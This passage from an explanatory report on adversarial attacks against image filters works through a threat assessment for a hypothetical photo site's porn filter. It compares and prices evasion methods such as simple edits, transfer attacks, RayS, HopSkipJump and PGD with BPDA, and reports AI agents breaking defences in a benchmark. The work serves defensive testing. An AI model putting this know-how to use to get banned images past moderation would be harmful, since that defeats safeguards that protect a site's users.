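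The contest did not penalise flags, but a real service might. Debenedetti and colleagues' lower estimate is that a flag costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, which would be $1.50 here. If the detector flagged half of the queries, the flags would add about $45 per page. Replacing the person with an agent would then reduce the total from about $165 to $47, of which about $45 would be for flags. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that as labour gets cheaper, penalties for flagged queries become a larger part of what still deters an attacker.

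Agents can already do some of the skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can write a program that breaks a defence against adversarial images, given the defence's paper and code. It contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidier, easier-to-understand ones from an online course. The table gives the share of defences broken, as reported in the paper's later conference version.

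| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

In the benchmark's first version, from March 2025, the best result on real research code was 21%. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so even 37% probably understates what agents can do now. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but agents automated some of them in this benchmark, which Tramèr helped create. In a March 2026 study, agents also devised stronger attack algorithms.

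Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which an agent might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the early results, because giving agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their success. A bigger difference from criminal attacks is that the agents had the defence's code, as an insider or a company testing its own filter would. An outsider's agent would have to start with queries or surrogates.

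Criminals are also adopting AI. In a 2026 article on ransomware, ISACA, a professional association for IT security and auditing, describes malware that writes scripts as it runs and rewrites its own code to evade detection. It expects AI to make tailored malware much cheaper. Malware that differs between victims gives defenders fewer common features to block, which bears directly on Berlin's argument, but attackers don't need gradients to rewrite code until it looks different.

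In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had made a similar forecast about attacks in general, expecting AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. As late as 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably.

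On 24 November, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, said attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to the agency. A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

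These accounts concern break-ins to computer systems, not the evasion of machine-learning detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about gradient attacks. They do suggest that attackers first use cheap labour to do more of what already works. The agents have behaved similarly. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

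An agent that makes a gradient attack easier also makes it easier to try a thousand blurred logos. If detectors learned to catch the simple tricks, agents would also help attackers change methods. A company that justifies a weak model by saying that attacking it takes skill should therefore check regularly whether agents can now supply that skill.

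## A worked threat assessment of an image filter

A hypothetical photo-sharing site bans pornographic pictures. Its filter resizes and compresses each upload, runs a model fine-tuned from a public one, and shows the user only "accepted" or "removed". Many real filters probably work similarly. Whether this filter is good enough depends on which attacker its operator has in mind.

### What the official guidance asks for

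*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2), describes an attacker's knowledge separately from their capabilities. Knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. Query access is one of six capabilities, which also include control over the training data and over the inputs to a deployed model.

The taxonomy supports more than one choice of attacker. Vassilev and colleagues study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case, but they call black-box attacks the most practical because these use interfaces open to ordinary users. They want testers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, so the site still has to decide which attackers it needs to stop.

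MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, lists four kinds of attacker access. An attacker may hold the full model, call it through a programming interface, reach it indirectly through a product that uses it, or have access to the physical place where the system collects its data. Users of the photo site have indirect access.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a real attacker has used a "realized" one in an incident. In release 2026.07, ATLAS rates white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer as "demonstrated". Only manual modification, in which the attacker edits an input by hand through trial and error, is rated "realized".

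This agrees with the study of phishing pages, but both the study and the ratings miss attacks that leave no trace of their method. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so the ratings can also change quickly, and an operator should note which release it used.

### From the attacker's aim to the choice of tests

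The attacker wants the site to accept a banned picture in a form that people will still want to look at, so the changes can be much larger than 8/255. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector, changes of 32/255 were noticeable but did not hide what the pictures showed. The operator should also decide whether the attacker needs to post one particular picture or would accept any picture from a large collection, because this affects which attack takes the least effort.

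The next step is to list the filter's components, and to mark which are public and which have a useful gradient.

| Component | What an outsider can learn | Does it have a useful gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing to 224 by 224 pixels | The size probably matches the public model's input; the method is one of a few common ones | Yes, if each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones |
| JPEG compression | The method is public, but the quality setting is private | No, because of rounding, but BPDA can supply a substitute |
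| Public base model | Everything, once the attacker knows which model it is | Yes |
| Parameters after fine-tuning | Private | Yes, for anyone who has them |
| Threshold for removal | Private | No, but an attack can target the score instead |
| Rules for suspending accounts | Partly published | No |

The base model's identity may be the easiest item on this list for attackers to discover. MITRE ATLAS notes that companies often train open-source architectures on their own data, and that attackers can look for the details in papers and engineering blogs. The operator can search its own publications for the same details. If it finds the base model's name, it should assume that attackers have a good surrogate.

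The filter returns only a verdict, so an outsider who relies on queries has to use a decision-based attack. The operator should check that the site reveals nothing else. For example, a removal notice that names the rule the picture broke would help an attacker tell whether the image model or another part of the site made the decision.

An outsider could also collect many pictures that partly resemble the filter's training data. Suya and colleagues think attackers will often have plenty of such data, but in their review of attacks published up to 2023, they found none designed for an attacker who has it and sees only verdicts. Tests with standard attacks may therefore underestimate what a determined outsider could do.

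Next, the operator estimates how many queries an attacker can make before suspension. Suppose the site suspends an account after seven removals. If the filter behaved like the ImageNet classifier described earlier, it would flag about three-quarters of the queries in a RayS attack, so each account would last about nine queries. It would flag about half the queries in a HopSkipJump attack, so each account would last about 14. A limit on total uploads would hardly affect either attack unless it were very strict.

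Training a surrogate on the filter's decisions would also use up accounts because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, the attacker needs examples of flagged pictures. Submitting 10,000 training pictures would use up about 714 accounts if the filter removed half of them, whereas downloading the public base model would use none.

These facts suggest four tests:

1. Simple edits. Apply changes such as inverted colours, blur and specks to a set of banned pictures, and submit each result once.
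2. Transfer. Alter the pictures using the base model and several unrelated public models as surrogates, averaging over likely resizing and compression settings. Submit each result once.
3. Queries. Run RayS and HopSkipJump using only the verdicts, and record total and flagged queries separately.
4. Full access. Run PGD on the private score, with BPDA for the compression step, and then run Square Attack on the same score.

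An operator who assumes the attacker knows everything about the system would put most of their effort into the fourth test. One who prefers to judge the system from outside would rely on the first three, and one who plans by cost would start with the simple edits.

The test of simple edits is worth running because Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks on face recognition that were no more sophisticated. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some used deepfakes, but others used masks, or pictures or videos of someone else. US prosecutors later said that a man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

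### Pricing the attacks

Assume that each query costs the attacker $0.001 and that each flagged query costs a further $1. The $1 would make sense if an account cost $7 to set up and survived until its seventh removal. Using the earlier query counts for a perturbation of 8/255, the two decision-based attacks cost

$$\text{RayS: } 328 \times \$0.001 + 244 \times \$1 \approx \$244$$

$$\text{HopSkipJump: } 3{,}591 \times \$0.001 + 1{,}789 \times \$1 \approx \$1{,}793$$

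per picture. Flags make up more than 99% of both totals.

The counts are medians for an ImageNet classifier, and the prices are assumptions. A filter that resizes and compresses uploads could take more queries to fool or force the attacker to accept a larger change. Even on the ImageNet classifier, about half of the pictures would still need a change of more than 8/255 at this point in the attack. With the counts from the commercial detector, RayS would cost $172 and its stealthier version $79, but the changes would be larger, at 32/255.

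Someone with a large collection of pictures could avoid searching altogether. They could alter each picture in advance, upload it once and move on to the next if the site removes it. If a share $s$ of the pictures gets through, each success takes $1/s$ uploads on average, of which $(1-s)/s$ are flagged. With a set-up cost of $S$ spread over $N$ successes, the cost per accepted picture is

$$C = \frac{S}{N} + \frac{c_0}{s} + c_{\text{flagged}}\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

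where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one.

Suppose simple edits cost $10 to set up and work on 5% of pictures, near the low end of what Alecci and colleagues measured on commercial services. Suppose also that a transfer attack costs $500 to set up and works on 20%, close to the average for the better attack in the study of 60 deepfake detectors. The attacker wants the filter to accept ten pictures. The table gives the cost per picture, excluding any set-up cost for RayS and HopSkipJump.

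| Cost of a flag | RayS | HopSkipJump | Simple edits | Transfer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0.33 | $3.59 | $1.02 | $50 |
| $0.01 | $2.77 | $21 | $1.21 | $50 |
| $0.10 | $25 | $182 | $2.92 | $50 |
| $1 | $244 | $1,793 | $20 | $54 |
| $10 | $2,440 | $17,894 | $191 | $90 |

RayS is the cheapest of the four only if a flag costs less than about a third of a cent. Simple edits are cheapest from there up to about $3.27 per flag. Above that, transfer is cheapest because it has only four pictures flagged for each success, compared with 19 for simple edits. Transfer becomes cheaper than RayS at about 21 cents per flag.

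For an attacker who wants 1,000 pictures accepted, the set-up cost of transfer falls to 50 cents per picture. Transfer then beats simple edits once a flag costs more than about 3 cents. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the attack as well as the penalty for a flag, and a different success rate would also change it.

Harsher penalties mostly deter attackers who search with queries. If each flag costs the attacker $2 instead of $1, a RayS attack costs $244 more, while a transfer attack costs only $4 more. An operator who suspends accounts sooner may therefore see fewer long searches and more images that attackers prepared elsewhere.

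Someone who needs one particular picture accepted can't swap it for another if none of the simple edits work. RayS always ends with a version that the filter accepts, so $244 may be a reasonable price for them. A spammer who earns $30 from each accepted picture would not pay that, but could still profit from simple edits at $20.

### Reading the test results together

The white-box and query attacks are comparable only if they use the same pictures and perturbation budget and both have to get past the whole filter. In the table, an attack "succeeds" if it gets a substantial share of banned pictures accepted within the budget.

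| White-box attack | Query attack | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The filter has weaknesses that the query attack did not find | Try a longer search and transfer from the base model; protect the parameters |
| Fails | Succeeds | The white-box test is faulty, possibly because of gradient masking | Fix the test and discard its first result |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model is weak, and keeping it secret gives little protection | Compare the costs of the attacks, then improve the model |
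| Fails | Fails | The filter is robust within the budget, or both attacks are weak | Remove the limit on changes and check that the attacks then succeed |

Suppose PGD gets 4% of the banned pictures past the filter and RayS gets 60% past it. The white-box result of 4% is too low, perhaps because the tester ran PGD without BPDA for the compression step. If PGD with BPDA then gets 90% past, the operator should use 90% as its white-box result.

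The results are harder to judge when a white-box attack succeeds but a query attack fails. DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence, gave similar results. Because the photo site's model comes from a public one, outsiders can do more than submit queries, so the transfer test is the next result to check. If pictures altered using the public model often pass the filter, outsiders can benefit from gradients without the private parameters.

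Even when both attacks succeed, the operator's response depends on which attacker it assumes. Suppose PGD gets 90% of pictures past the filter, RayS needs 244 flagged queries per picture, and simple edits work on 5%. An operator who assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the filter would reject it. One who assumes an attacker who can only query the filter might accept it, because RayS would use up 35 accounts per picture. One who plans by cost would address the simple edits first, since they are the cheapest attack at $1 per flag.

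Some simple edits, such as inverting the colours, are easy to counter. The filter could check each picture's negative as well as the picture itself, which would double the computation and might cause some extra false alarms. Raff and colleagues call a risk "solvable" if readily available techniques can deal with it without a robust model, and inverted colours seem to fit that description.

Making the model itself harder to fool has bigger drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches the most promising: training on adversarial inputs, randomised smoothing (which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction) and formal verification. The first two tend to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and verification takes a lot of computation.

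Raff and colleagues extend their break-even calculation to include the extra cost of building a robust model. If every mistake costs the same amount $c$, and the robust model adds $D$ to the cost of each upload, it is worth having when

$$c > \frac{D}{pA - z}$$

provided that $pA$ is larger than $z$. As before, $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ is the share of uploads that are attacks, and $z$ is the accuracy lost. Suppose robust training costs an extra $100,000, spread over ten million uploads, so $D$ is one cent. With 95% accuracy, attacks making up 1% of uploads and a loss of half a percentage point, the robust model pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $2.22. If it loses a full percentage point, it never does.

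### When to test again

A new or retrained model needs all four tests. The operator can start with a quick check for old weaknesses by resubmitting the altered pictures that got past the previous version. Even if the new model blocks them, the operator still has to run new attacks, because the model may have different weaknesses. Changing only the threshold leaves the gradients the same but may change how many pictures pass.

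If the site began to show scores, the operator would need to run the query test with Square Attack, as an outsider would. The white-box result would stay the same. Hiding the scores again would not remove any surrogate model that an attacker had already trained on them.

New resizing or compression settings affect every test. A perturbation that the old settings removed may survive the new ones, and a substitute gradient that suited the old compression may no longer work well enough. The operator should also remeasure accuracy on unaltered pictures.

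If only the suspension rules change, the operator can keep its test results and recalculate the prices. This is one reason Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately. A leak of the fine-tuned parameters would also leave the white-box result unchanged, but it would make that result relevant to outsiders.
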